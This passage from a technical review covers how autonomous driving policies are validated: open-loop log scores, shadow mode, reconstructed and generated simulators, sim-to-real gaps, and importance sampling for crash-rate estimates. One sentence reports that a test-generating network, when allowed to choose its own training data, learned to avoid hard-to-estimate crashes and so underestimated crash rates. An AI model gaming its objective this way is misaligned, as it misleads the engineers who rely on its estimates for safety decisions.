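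Aich and colleagues got less encouraging results from 82 variants of one type of policy on longer CARLA routes. NAVSIM's score predicted driving less well there than on nuPlan, and the best existing measure had a correlation of 0.61. Their own measure, which gives more weight to errors at moments when repeated runs of the same policy disagree, reached 0.69. But on a small remote-controlled car outdoors, a plain average of the steering and speed errors tracked the driving score better. Many of the 82 variants were the same network with random parts switched off, so the differences between them may not resemble those between the systems developers usually compare.

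NAVSIM has a correlation of 0.90 with Bench2Drive, but Bench2Drive is itself a simulator, with artificial images and scripted conflicts. LaWanle's developers avoid CARLA benchmarks because a policy can overfit to them. Even if Bench2Drive had a correlation of 0.90 with real driving, NAVSIM's correlation with real driving could be anywhere from 0.62 to 1. Neither study measured the correlation with real driving in full-sized cars. Developers would also need paired real tests to turn the scores into estimates of real performance.

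The correlation may also weaken as developers train on the score. Hydra-MDP, for example, learns to predict such rule-based scores. According to *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), reinforcement learning on open-loop scores can make a policy accept smaller safety margins to make more progress. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends combining at least one score from real logs with one reactive closed-loop test. This seems the sensible minimum for research. Developers can still use log scores to discard bad versions before running slower tests.

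### Running a new policy silently

Benchmarks use existing recordings. In shadow mode, a company installs a new policy on cars already in service. The policy receives live sensor data and plans continuously, but a human or the current software does the driving. When the plan differs from the actual driving, the car can save the recording for engineers to examine. According to *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023), Tesla was the first to explicitly propose this for mass-produced cars, to select useful data. Engineers can also run the comparison later on stored recordings.

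The advantage is scale. If 100,000 cars each drive 30 miles a day, the new policy processes 3 million miles of real traffic daily, including weather and road layouts that no engineer thought to test. Engineers can check whether the software runs fast enough on the car's own computer, and they can measure some mistakes directly. If the policy calls for emergency braking on an empty road and the driver carries on safely, the braking would have been unnecessary. A day with no unnecessary braking requests would support an upper limit of one per million miles, at 95% confidence.

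Missed dangers are harder to measure. Suppose a child runs into the road and the driver brakes, while the new policy plans to continue. Half a second later the car is slowing down, so the recording can't show whether the policy would have braked in time. Engineers can simulate the policy's plan from that moment, as NAVSIM does, but they must assume how the child would have moved. Like any open-loop test, shadow mode would also miss policy A's drift.

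When the new policy and the driver disagree, either may be wrong, or both may be safe. At one disagreement per 100 miles, the fleet would produce 30,000 recordings a day, and engineers would need a reliable test oracle to sort them. If the driver and the policy make the same mistake, the comparison won't detect it. The fleet would cover 275 million miles in about three months, but a low death rate over that distance would be evidence that whoever was driving was safe, not that the new policy is.

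## Simulators built from driving data

Detecting a drift like policy A's requires a closed-loop simulator, which must generate sensor data for wherever the policy steers the car. Developers increasingly build these simulators from recorded drives. Testing in them reveals failures that scoring a policy on logs does not, but there is much less evidence that the results hold on the road.

### One simulated second

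Suppose a human drove at a steady 20 metres per second, and a simulator restarts that drive with a new policy. The simulation runs in steps of a tenth of a second. In each step, a renderer produces camera images for the car's current position, and the policy plans a path from them. A controller converts the path into steering and braking, and a physics model calculates the car's position at the end of the step. The simulator then moves the other road users and checks for collisions.

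If the policy brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the car covers 18 metres in the first second instead of the 20 the human driver covered. The image at that point must show the road from two metres further back than the human's camera was. After 20 seconds the two drives may have little in common.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's open-source simulator AlpaSim runs this loop as separate programs for rendering, driving, physics and traffic. A tester can swap one renderer for another and keep everything else the same.

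*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests several planners in 433 AlpaSim scenes. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays four metres from its route. Otherwise the score depends on progress.

| Planner | NAVSIM score, from logs | AlpaSim score (0 to 1) | Scenes scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.35 | 217 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.33 | 245 |
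| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.19 | 299 |
| TransFuser, retrained in AlpaSim | 88.6 | 0.77 | 63 |
| Lao Siji, trained in AlpaSim | 88.5 | 0.91 | 35 |

DrivoR had the best log score but scored zero in half the scenes. For the three planners with no closed-loop training, leaving the road or the route caused 52% to 65% of the zero scores. Policy A makes this kind of error, and the log scores did little to reveal it.

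Part of Lao Siji's lead comes from training in this simulator, though on scenes other than the test scenes. On HUGSIM, another simulator built from recorded scenes, it scored 0.460 without extra training, about the same as WA-JEPA's 0.461. A developer choosing between the two planners would therefore reach a different conclusion depending on the simulator.

Some failures also come from the simulator itself. When Gao and colleagues passed their policy's plans directly to AlpaSim's controller, the car spun in 32 of the 433 scenes. The controller is designed to reach each planned position and has no penalty on steering, so when a plan needed more braking than the brakes could deliver, the controller turned the wheel instead. A tester who looked only at the scores would have blamed the policy. Gao's team added a software layer to prevent the spins.

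### Replayed and reactive traffic

The simplest way to move the other road users is to replay their recorded movements, as the AlpaSim runs above do. These movements are realistic because real people made them, but those people were responding to a different driver. If the policy drives 2 metres per second more slowly than the human did, a replayed car that starts 20 metres behind will run into it after ten seconds.

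In one failure shown in *DriveE2E*, which also replays its traffic, the planner VAD pulled away too slowly while going straight on, and the vehicle behind hit it. A human driving that vehicle would probably have braked. In NVIDIA's tests of its Alpamayo 1.5 policy over 574 scenes, rear collisions account for 5.3 percentage points of the 6.9% collision rate. If the vehicles behind were replaying a log, some of these collisions are weak evidence about the policy.

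Testers can ignore collisions that the tested car did not cause, as the AlpaSim score does. But this does not help with merging, where a driver often relies on another driver making room. A replayed car makes room only if it did so in the recording.

Reactive agents choose their own movements during the run. One common rule, the Intelligent Driver Model, sets the acceleration of a following car to

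a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], with s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its driver's preferred speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, and Δv the speed at which the gap is closing. The desired gap s\* depends on a minimum gap s₀, a time headway T, the maximum acceleration a and a comfortable braking rate b. In one example, a car follows 30 metres behind the tested car at 20 metres per second, with v₀ = 25, s₀ = 2, T = 1.5, a = 1 and b = 2. If the tested car also drives at 20 metres per second, the follower slows at about 0.5 metres per second squared. If the tested car slows to 15, the follower brakes at about 4.5.

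This removes the artificial rear collisions, but it also removes those an inattentive driver would cause, because the simulated driver always pays attention. Developers can instead train agents to imitate recorded drivers. DriveE2E leaves out reactive agents for now. It argues that existing models can behave unstably at busy junctions, that there are no robust criteria for judging whether the interactions are realistic, and that running such a model for every road user would make large tests impractical.

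Even a perfect replay of a car's log can leave out road users, because the log contains only those the car's sensors detected. It may omit a cyclist hidden behind a bus, who would matter if the policy took another path. DriveE2E avoids this by using cameras mounted high above 15 junctions in Beijing. When DriveE2E removed everyone the tested car's cameras could not see, VAD's driving score rose from 62.3 to 65.9 and UniAD's from 77.6 to 78.5, while a third planner's fell from 48.5 to 46.7. The effect is small and inconsistent, but the incomplete scenes were easier for most of the planners.

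### Reconstructing a recorded scene

By default, AlpaSim produces its images with NuRec, NVIDIA's neural reconstruction software. NuRec represents a scene as a very large number of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs, a technique known as 3D Gaussian splatting. The software renders the blobs from a recorded camera position, compares the result with the real image, adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference, and repeats this for all the images.

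New views rendered near the recorded path are good enough to catch policy A as it drifts out of its lane. Farther from the path, the software has to render things that no camera recorded. If the human driver passed a parked van on its left, the recording doesn't show the van's right side. A policy that passes on the right needs that view, and the reconstruction may show blurred surfaces, ghost images, holes or floating shapes. The policy might brake for a floating shape or fail to notice a car that has partly dissolved, and neither mistake would be evidence of how it drives on a real road. Reconstruction also has trouble with moving limbs and windscreen wipers, and it cannot easily turn a dry afternoon into a snowstorm.

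NVIDIA's researchers measured how image quality changes with distance from the recorded path. They saved the paths that policies had driven in AlpaSim, rendered each one with both NuRec and their world model OmniDreams, and compared the videos with real ones using the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which measures how much the statistical features of two sets of videos differ. Lower scores are better. The two renderers scored similarly near the recorded path, but farther away NuRec's score worsened rapidly while OmniDreams's stayed much more stable.

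### Generating the scene

A world model has learned from many drives how roads, cars and weather look and change, so it can fill in what the recording lacks. NVIDIA built OmniDreams by training a general video model on about 21,500 hours of driving from 15 countries. Each run starts from one real image, a text description of the conditions, and a diagram of the lanes and road users. AlpaSim then moves the car and updates the diagram, and OmniDreams generates matching video, using its own earlier frames to keep the scene consistent.

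AlpaSim, rather than the world model, calculates where the car goes, so a collision check can use AlpaSim's positions instead of the video. The video and the positions could still disagree. To test for this, NVIDIA ran existing detection software on the generated video and checked whether it found vehicles and lane markings where the diagram had put them. The final version of the world model scored 0.83 out of 1 for lane markings, slightly better than the slower model it was derived from. A faster image decoder slightly lowered both the vehicle and lane scores.

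NVIDIA also trained a variant that can animate something present in the first image but missing from the diagram, such as an unusual animal. This helps show how a policy reacts to the animal, but a collision check based on the diagram would not detect a crash with it.

Generating video has other drawbacks. Image quality declines during a run, with the FVD rising from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second run to 268.4 in the last five. Rendering one camera in real time takes one high-end GB300 processor, and NVIDIA used 16 to render four cameras at up to 105 frames per second. The four-camera version also generates 16 frames at once, and the paths of the car and everyone else must stay fixed for the 0.53 seconds they cover. If a child steps out just after a batch begins, the policy cannot respond until the next one, and a car travelling at 20 metres per second may cover more than ten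 metres before then. A real car would not have this delay, so some collisions in the simulator may be ones the policy would have avoided on the road.

Waymo announced its World Model in February 2026. It adapts Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and generates lidar data (distances measured by laser) as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout and the other road users, or describe a scene in words. They can test whether a car that yielded during a drive could safely have gone first, or convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. The demonstrations include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, a vehicle driving the wrong way and an elephant.

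The announcement contains demonstrations but no measurements. Waymo states that its software has driven billions of miles in virtual worlds and nearly 200 million on real roads without a driver, but gives no figure for how often the World Model's outcomes match real ones. For a scene such as an elephant on the road, there may be no real drives to compare with. The scene can still help engineers find faults. If the car accelerates towards the elephant, they have something to investigate, even if some details of the scene are wrong. A pass is harder to interpret, because the generated elephant may be easier to detect than a real one, or may behave in ways that are easier for the car to handle.

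The British developer Wayve has a similar series of models called GAIA. GAIA-2 let engineers control the weather, the other road users, the car's motion and the camera arrangement. GAIA-3 followed in December 2025.

### NVIDIA's comparison of two simulators

NVIDIA tested whether OmniDreams produces the same results as NuRec. Its researchers ran four policies through 501 scenes of 20 seconds each, once with each renderer, and counted collisions and departures from the road. The policies ranked in the same order with both renderers. NVIDIA argues that because a reconstruction closely resembles the real recording near the original path, agreement with NuRec is direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful substitute for the real world.

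The result supports a narrower conclusion. Four policies can be ranked in 24 ways, so the rankings are fairly unlikely to match by luck. But three of the four were the same policy, Alpamayo 1.5, with four, two or one of its cameras. Even a rough simulator would probably show that a car drives worse with fewer cameras. The fourth, which NVIDIA had built from OmniDreams itself, came first under both renderers.

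Both sets of runs also used AlpaSim's traffic and physics. If the simulated brakes were too strong or the other drivers too predictable, both sets of runs would be wrong in the same way, and the error could be found by comparing them with real drives but not with each other.

Finally, the researchers counted an incident only if the car was within four metres of the recorded path. This suits a comparison with NuRec, whose images deteriorate further out. But the main reason to use a world model is to test cars beyond that distance, where the evidence is the FVD, which measures only how the video looks.

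### Actions missing from the training data

A world model can generate realistic video that shows the wrong consequence of an action. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is likely for actions that human drivers rarely take. The model learns p(o′ | o, a), the probability of the next observation o′ given the current observation o and action a, from recordings in which humans chose the actions. It is therefore reliable only for combinations of situation and action that those humans produced often enough.

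For example, recorded drivers waiting behind a stationary lorry almost never accelerate until it has begun to move. A model trained on these recordings may learn to associate acceleration with a departing lorry. If a faulty policy then accelerates towards a stationary lorry, the model may generate a video in which the lorry drives off, so the policy passes a test in which it should have crashed.

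This is a serious problem for testing, because the dangerous actions of a bad policy are the ones that careful drivers avoid, so more recordings of careful driving would not help much. The risk is smaller in a system like OmniDreams, where the lorry's position comes from the simulator and not the world model. But learned traffic agents can have the same flaw if their training data has no examples of one vehicle driving at another.

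### The five-level ladder

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels that a world model should meet before anyone uses its results as safety evidence. Each level requires the ones below it.

| Level | What the developer must show | What the results then support |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic and stays stable | No conclusion about the policy |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different videos | The simulator responds to the policy |
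| L2 | Reactions match real behaviour within declared conditions and a declared length of run, and the simulator rejects anything outside them | Verdicts within those limits |
| L3 | Testers can tell the simulator's failures from the policy's | Diagnosis of failures, including those outside the limits |
| L4 | Results within the limits correlate with real results | Use as safety evidence |

The ladder is a proposal, and parts of it are not yet practical. L2 requires detecting when a world model has left the conditions it learned from, but Oefinger and colleagues note that no general method exists for doing this. L3 requires data on real failures, which are scarce. The spinning car in AlpaSim shows why L3 matters even for a simulator with an ordinary physics model.

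L4 also seems too weak for estimating crash rates, because a simulator that always reports half the true rate could still reach it.

Oefinger's team tried out the lower levels on two openly available driving world models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They gave each model 400 real starting scenes and commanded one of eight manoeuvres, such as a left curve or a stop. A separate network then estimated from each generated video which manoeuvre the car had performed and what path it had taken.

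| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| FVD variant more sensitive to motion errors (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Videos ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Longest run with an average error within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

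Vista produced better-looking video, but Epona followed commands better on every measure. Both pass L1 because they showed the right manoeuvre more often than a model that did not respond to commands, which would show it in only about one video in eight.

The experiment shows that a developer cannot infer from good images that a world model follows the policy's actions. It compared only two models, however, so it cannot show how often a model with good images fails to follow the actions, and the FVD gap between the two is small. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because Vista's videos came from an earlier benchmark while the team generated Epona's with its own adapter. The estimating network makes errors averaging 0.77 metres on real video, but the difference between the models is much larger.

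The last row of the table is the closest the test comes to L2, but its 1.8-metre tolerance is generous. The team chose that distance because it is half the width of a US lane, but a car whose centre is 1.8 metres off has half its body in the next lane. In the earlier braking example, the car needs three seconds to react and stop. Vista's limit of 1.6 seconds would end that test mid-braking, and Epona's would barely be long enough. Both models were also poor at starting and stopping. None of these measurements compares the generated motion with how a real car would have moved, so neither model has reached L2.

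### When a smaller gap changes the verdict

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies and found that 76% tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Simulated results were directly compared with real ones in 132 studies, but 107 studies measured differences in sensor data or perception, while only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. Claims about closed-loop driving need a reference in which the scene, the sensing and the vehicle control are all real, and 55 studies had one.

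Among the studies that tested a complete driving system, 29 used modular systems and eight used end-to-end ones. The review covers only peer-reviewed work since 2018, so it leaves out unpublished and company evidence.

Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a more realistic simulator doesn't necessarily give more reliable test results. Better images may leave the policy's behaviour unchanged, whereas a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure if the car only just stops in time. They recommend running the same scenarios in simulation and in reality and reporting all four combinations of pass and fail, because overall agreement can be misleading. If 90 of 100 scenarios pass in both, five fail only in simulation and five fail only in reality, the results agree 90% of the time, but none of the five real failures occurred in simulation.

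*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared simple simulators with detailed ones for two driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX. The simple simulators gave the driving software the true positions of all objects and used a basic model of the car's motion. The detailed ones added realistic physics and, for one of the two systems, simulated laser sensing. In 592 scenarios, the two kinds of simulator agreed 78.5% of the time for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX.

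Nearly all of this agreement was on passes. Both simulators reported a failure in 1.7% of scenarios, while at least one did in about 23% for Autoware Mini and 39% for FrenetiX. Given the failure rates that Sorokin and colleagues report, unrelated results would agree in about 77% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 67% for FrenetiX. This is close to the observed agreement, so the less detailed simulator's results contained almost no information about the detailed simulator's. The paper is inconsistent about which simulator reported more failures, but this does not affect the calculation.

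When the team used only the simpler simulator to search for failures in a scenario where another car cuts in, six searches of about 600 tests each found none that also occurred in the detailed simulator. Searches in the detailed simulator found 129 failures on average, with about half as many tests. Sorokin's method uses both simulators and sends a scenario to the simpler one only when a classifier predicts that they will agree. Even then, when the team reran a sample of the scenarios that had passed in the simpler simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one for Autoware Mini's emergency braking and 16% for FrenetiX.

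This study has no road data, so the detailed simulators may also be wrong. But it shows that two reasonable simulators can disagree about most of the failures, so it is risky to trust either without comparing it with real driving.

DriveE2E makes such a comparison for perception. A detector trained on its simulated images scored 0.632 on similar images but only 0.129 on the real images of nuScenes. A detector trained on real images scored 0.591 on nuScenes. The paper attributes most of the drop to differences between the cameras, and notes that detectors also lose accuracy when moved between two real cars with different sensors.

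They did not run a controlled comparison of complete driving systems on the road, for two reasons. Traffic at a real junction never repeats, so the test would be different for each policy, and controlling the traffic could endanger other road users. Installing a research policy in a real car also takes a lot of engineering, because it must run fast enough, work with different sensors and operate real steering and brakes.

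The first reason is weaker than it seems. Fremont and colleagues avoided the problem by using a closed track and a dummy pedestrian. On public roads, testers could compare policies over many drives by how often each one brakes hard or needs a safety driver to intervene, without repeating any situation exactly. The second reason is an obstacle for a university group, but a company that operates its policy on its own cars has overcome it. It could restart a sample of its real drives in the simulator with the same software and publish how often the outcomes match. It could also use the paired real and simulated outcomes to correct its simulated failure rates, as methods such as Sim2Val do.

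## Searching for rare failures and estimating how often they occur

Even in a perfectly realistic simulator, a good car rarely crashes, so most simulated driving reveals nothing about its failures. Engineers therefore use methods that reach failures sooner, either to find examples of them or to estimate how often they occur. A developer can start repairing the car from a single example, but someone deciding whether to allow it on the road needs the probability of failure. A collection of examples doesn't supply that probability, because a search that returns 50 crashes may have found the same fault 50 times, and that fault might appear once in a thousand journeys or once in a billion. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that such searches usually cover only a limited part of the failure space.

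### Why random simulation is slow

The simplest way to estimate the probability is Monte Carlo simulation. The tester draws n situations at random, runs the car in each, and divides the number of failures by n. If the true chance of failure in a run is p, the standard error of this estimate, as a share of p, is

√((1 − p) / (pn)).

When failures are rare, the relative error of the estimated failure rate is almost exactly one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures. If the car fails once in a million runs, the tester needs 100 million runs. At 20 seconds each, these would take one computer 63 years to simulate in real time. If the car failed a tenth as often, reaching the same relative error would take ten times as long.

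### Drawing dangerous situations more often

Importance sampling reduces this number by making danger more common in the test and then correcting for it. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in real traffic, and let f(x) be 1 if the car fails in that situation and 0 if it doesn't. The tester chooses another distribution, q, in which dangerous situations are more likely. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

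p = Σ f(x) P(x) = Σ [f(x) P(x) / q(x)] q(x).

The right-hand side is an average over situations drawn from q. To estimate it, the tester draws n situations from q, gives each failure a weight of P(x)/q(x), adds up the weights and divides by n.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one run out of 10,000. The tested car crashes in one out of 100 of these cut-ins and never otherwise, so its failure rate is one in a million. The tester makes the dangerous cut-in happen in half of all runs, and gives each run with a cut-in a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, to correct for this. In 10,000 runs, there are about 5,000 dangerous cut-ins and 50 crashes. The weights of the crashes add up to 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 runs gives the correct rate of one in a million. Random simulation would have about a 1% chance of producing even one crash in 10,000 runs.

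A sampler that favoured the particular cut-ins that cause crashes would do better still. In an idealised case, it raises the failure rate to one run in ten, and every failure has the same weight, 0.00001. The relative error is then √(0.9/(0.1n)), or 3/√n, which falls to 10% after 900 runs instead of 100 million.

Real samplers fall short of this, largely because the failures they find have different weights. If one of 90 failures has 100 times the weight of each of the others, it contributes more than half of the estimate. If a second batch of runs included no such failure, its estimate would be about half as large.

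### Failures that the sampler misses

The method is valid only if q assigns a nonzero probability to every situation in which the car can fail, and in practice a tiny probability is little better than zero. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proved that a sampler that misses one kind of failure can produce an estimate that is far too low but looks precise.

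Their example can be restated with a merging car whose speed follows a bell curve. Suppose the tested car crashes if the merging car is at least 4 standard deviations faster than average, which happens in 32 runs per million, or at least 3.6 standard deviations slower, which happens in 159. The true failure rate is then 191 per million. The testers know only about the fast merging cars, so they centre their sampler on a speed 4 standard deviations above the average. About half of their runs end in a crash. After 10,000 runs, their estimate is close to 32 per million, with an apparent error of about 2%, but the true rate is about six times as high.

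This estimate is still unbiased in the mathematical sense, because it would be right on average over endless repetitions. But the sampler draws a slow enough merging car only once in about 70 trillion runs, so running the test for longer makes the wrong estimate look more precise without correcting it.

As a precaution, testers can draw some of the runs from ordinary traffic. If they do this for 1,000 of their 10,000 runs, they have only a 15% chance of seeing a crash with a slow merging car. To rule out missed failures that occur as often as once in a million runs, they would need three million ordinary runs without one, by the same rule as for failure-free miles. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to study failures that testers know how to provoke, but to claim that no other failures matter, they need either a very large number of ordinary runs or independent knowledge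 of how the car behaves.

Arief and colleagues propose calculating an upper bound on the failure probability instead. They train a classifier on a first batch of runs to find a region that contains all the failures, then use importance sampling to estimate the probability of that region. If the region is too large, the bound overestimates the failure probability, which is safer than underestimating it. But the guarantee holds only if making a failing situation more extreme never makes it safe. A learned policy may not meet this condition, because it may fail at a parameter value between two that it handles safely.

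### Searching for the likeliest crash

Testers who don't know where the failures are can search for them. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm controls the car's surroundings and looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a crash. Researchers first used the method on aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that it found several kinds of near mid-air collision in a prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system. The researchers gave these findings to the developers, and the results contributed to the system's certification case.

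Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. At each step, the algorithm chooses how the pedestrians accelerate and what errors to add to the car's sensor readings. It then receives a reward of

−log(1 + M),

where M measures how far these choices are from average behaviour. Walking straight on costs nothing, and a sudden swerve costs a lot. If the run ends without a collision, the algorithm loses 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian. Over many runs, it learns to cause collisions with as little unusual behaviour as it can.

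The car followed a version of the Intelligent Driver Model that ignored pedestrians until they were in the road. The algorithm found a collision in each of three set-ups. In one, a pedestrian walked out from the kerb and the car reacted too late, which exposed a real fault. In the other two, a pedestrian turned towards the car. Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for these two collisions and said they did not show the designer how to improve the car. They suggest searching only for collisions that are the car's fault, but the tester then needs a test oracle that can assign blame.

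Searching for the most likely crash finds a path to failure but doesn't estimate the failure rate. The car's overall risk depends on whether that crash is one of millions of similar ones or almost the only one.

### A commercial truck planner

Most early demonstrations used simple driving models that crash easily. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks, and some of its co-authors are from the developer, Torc Robotics. In the simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck, and random errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position. The simple Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40% of random runs, while the commercial planner had no crashes in 2,000.

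Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, and diffusion-based failure sampling did so in 3.1%. The diffusion method trains a generative model on sequences of position errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains on those and repeats. Each method had already used 1,000 training runs, so counting only the 300 runs overstates how much they reduce the number of runs needed compared with random simulation. Even so, 87.7% of the training runs for adaptive stress testing ended in collisions, while random simulation found none in twice as many runs.

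Adaptive stress testing had the higher crash rate but was not clearly more useful, because it tended to find one pattern of errors and repeat it, which researchers call mode collapse. The generative model found failures that were more varied and more likely under the assumed errors. It produced nine collisions. Warner and colleagues classified five as planner failures and four as unavoidable, because avoiding those four would have taken more braking than the truck could deliver. However, earlier braking might have prevented some of the four, since the required braking passed the truck's limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average.

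The researchers assumed the truck's sensor errors rather than measuring them. They used a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of one metre along the road, plus two centimetres for every metre of distance, and treated this as the worst performance that a specification would allow. They argue that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe. But in their model, the error at each moment is independent of the previous one. A real detector may misplace a car in the same direction for many frames in a row, which would be extremely improbable under this model.

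### Traffic that learns when to be dangerous

To estimate a crash rate over a whole drive, testers have to combine search with importance sampling. But a drive contains thousands of decisions by other road users, and changing many of them makes the importance weights very uneven. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) showed that changing a few of these decisions is enough, with the traffic behaving naturally the rest of the time.

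In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when to make these changes. Every tenth of a second, their software looks for the nearby vehicle most able to cause a crash, based on how likely and how dangerous each of its manoeuvres is. The network then sets the probability that this vehicle makes the dangerous move. The other vehicles follow a model of human driving.

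The weight of a whole run is the product of the weights at the altered moments. Suppose the probability that a human driver cuts in at a particular moment is one in 10,000, and the network raises it to one in ten. If the vehicle cuts in, the run's weight is multiplied by 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. If it doesn't, the weight is multiplied by 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at the related task of causing as many crashes as possible, because of the "curse of rarity" that Liu and Feng describe. "Dense" reinforcement learning discards the moments when nothing dangerous could happen and connects the critical ones directly. In the simplest highway test, it discarded 99.78% of time steps.

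The network must not select its own training data. When Feng and colleagues let it do so, tests in the resulting traffic underestimated the crash rate, because a network rewarded for consistent estimates can learn to avoid crashes that are difficult to estimate. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that selected the dangerous move 1% of the time.

The table shows how many tests it takes to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence. The figures for ordinary traffic on the tracks are calculated, because running the tests would have taken millions of laps.

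| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the 400-metre highway, the researchers checked the method against 234 million runs in ordinary simulated traffic. The two crash rates agreed, but the ordinary runs contained only about 37 crashes, so the comparison could have missed an error of 20% or more.

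In the track tests, a real car running the open-source autopilot Autoware drove among virtual vehicles. The speed-up was much larger than in simulation, but it depended on a simpler traffic model. The team used this model because it expected the full one to require around 10,000 laps, too many for an academic group. The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so it did not have to detect them. The experiment shows that the method can work with a physical car, but the speed-up of about 2,000 in simulation is the better guide to how much testing the method saves.

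### A crash rate for Autoware

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, develop this approach into a test that independent assessors could run without access to the car's software. In *Part II*, they apply it to a newer version of Autoware. The car drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's urban test track, and had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan (about three per million miles).

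The test also turned up faults that nobody had specified in advance. At one small roundabout, Autoware sometimes got stuck after another car edged into its path. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position, which a fixed scenario could easily miss. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. Autoware also stopped at a green light for a car approaching a red light, because its prediction software did not account for traffic lights.

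This result is useful to Autoware's developers, but it is little evidence of how well the method works for a car that rarely crashes. At three crashes per thousand miles, ordinary random simulation would have estimated the rate to within 10% after about 33,000 miles. The method is most needed for cars that crash about as rarely as people do, but it is also hardest to check on those cars.

### How far the answer depends on the traffic model

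Every weight contains P(x), the probability of a situation in real traffic, which testers have to estimate with a model. If real drivers run red lights twice as often as the modelled ones, the estimated rate of crashes from red-light running will be half what it should be. The weights can't correct this error because they correct only for the difference between the test and the model. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) notes that testers of autonomous systems rarely have an explicit model of these probabilities. It uses a learned generative model as the starting distribution. This makes the weights computable, but the model may not generate situations as often as they occur in real traffic.

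In Liu and colleagues' model, each simulated driver sometimes fails to notice a neighbouring vehicle. The researchers tune these lapses until the mix of crash types resembles that in real crash records. The simulated human drivers then crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in reality. This comparison is a strong check on the situations that cause human crashes, but a weak one on situations that people handle easily and a machine may not, such as the car edging into the roundabout, because those do not appear in crash records. The researchers also had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times to compare with the simulation.

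In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead draw test cases from a very large study of everyday driving. They select cases that together resemble real traffic and still include high-risk ones. This makes the test more representative of real driving, although even a large study contains few examples of the rarest situations.

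### Implausible attacks

Importance sampling partly protects an estimate from absurd scenarios. If the model gives a probability of one in a billion to a pedestrian running straight at the car, the resulting crash barely affects the estimate. A search without weights lacks this protection. In *VP-AutoTest* (2025), for example, adversarial traffic raised the share of hazardous events (time to collision under 2.5 seconds) from 2.64% to 5.80%. The increase shows that the traffic became more challenging, but 5.80% isn't an estimate of how often such events would occur on the road.

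Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) warn in *SPHINX* that a generator rewarded only for causing failures may exploit loopholes in the simulator or settle on a narrow family of attacks. Crashes with different causes, such as noticing a vehicle too late or steering erratically, can also earn the same reward. Their method first examines which parts of the image the policy relied on and how uncertain it was, then generates scenarios that target the weakness this reveals. This should produce more useful training examples, but it requires access to the policy's internals, which an outside assessor usually lacks.

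### A new version with different failures

A sampler also contains assumptions about the car. Liu and colleagues use a model of human driving to predict which manoeuvres will endanger the tested car, so their test concentrates on situations that are dangerous for a human-like driver. If a new version of the car fails in other situations, the sampler can be less efficient than random simulation. For example, if the sampler draws those situations only a tenth as often as they occur in real traffic, estimating a failure rate of one in a million to within 10% would take a billion runs, ten times as many as random simulation.

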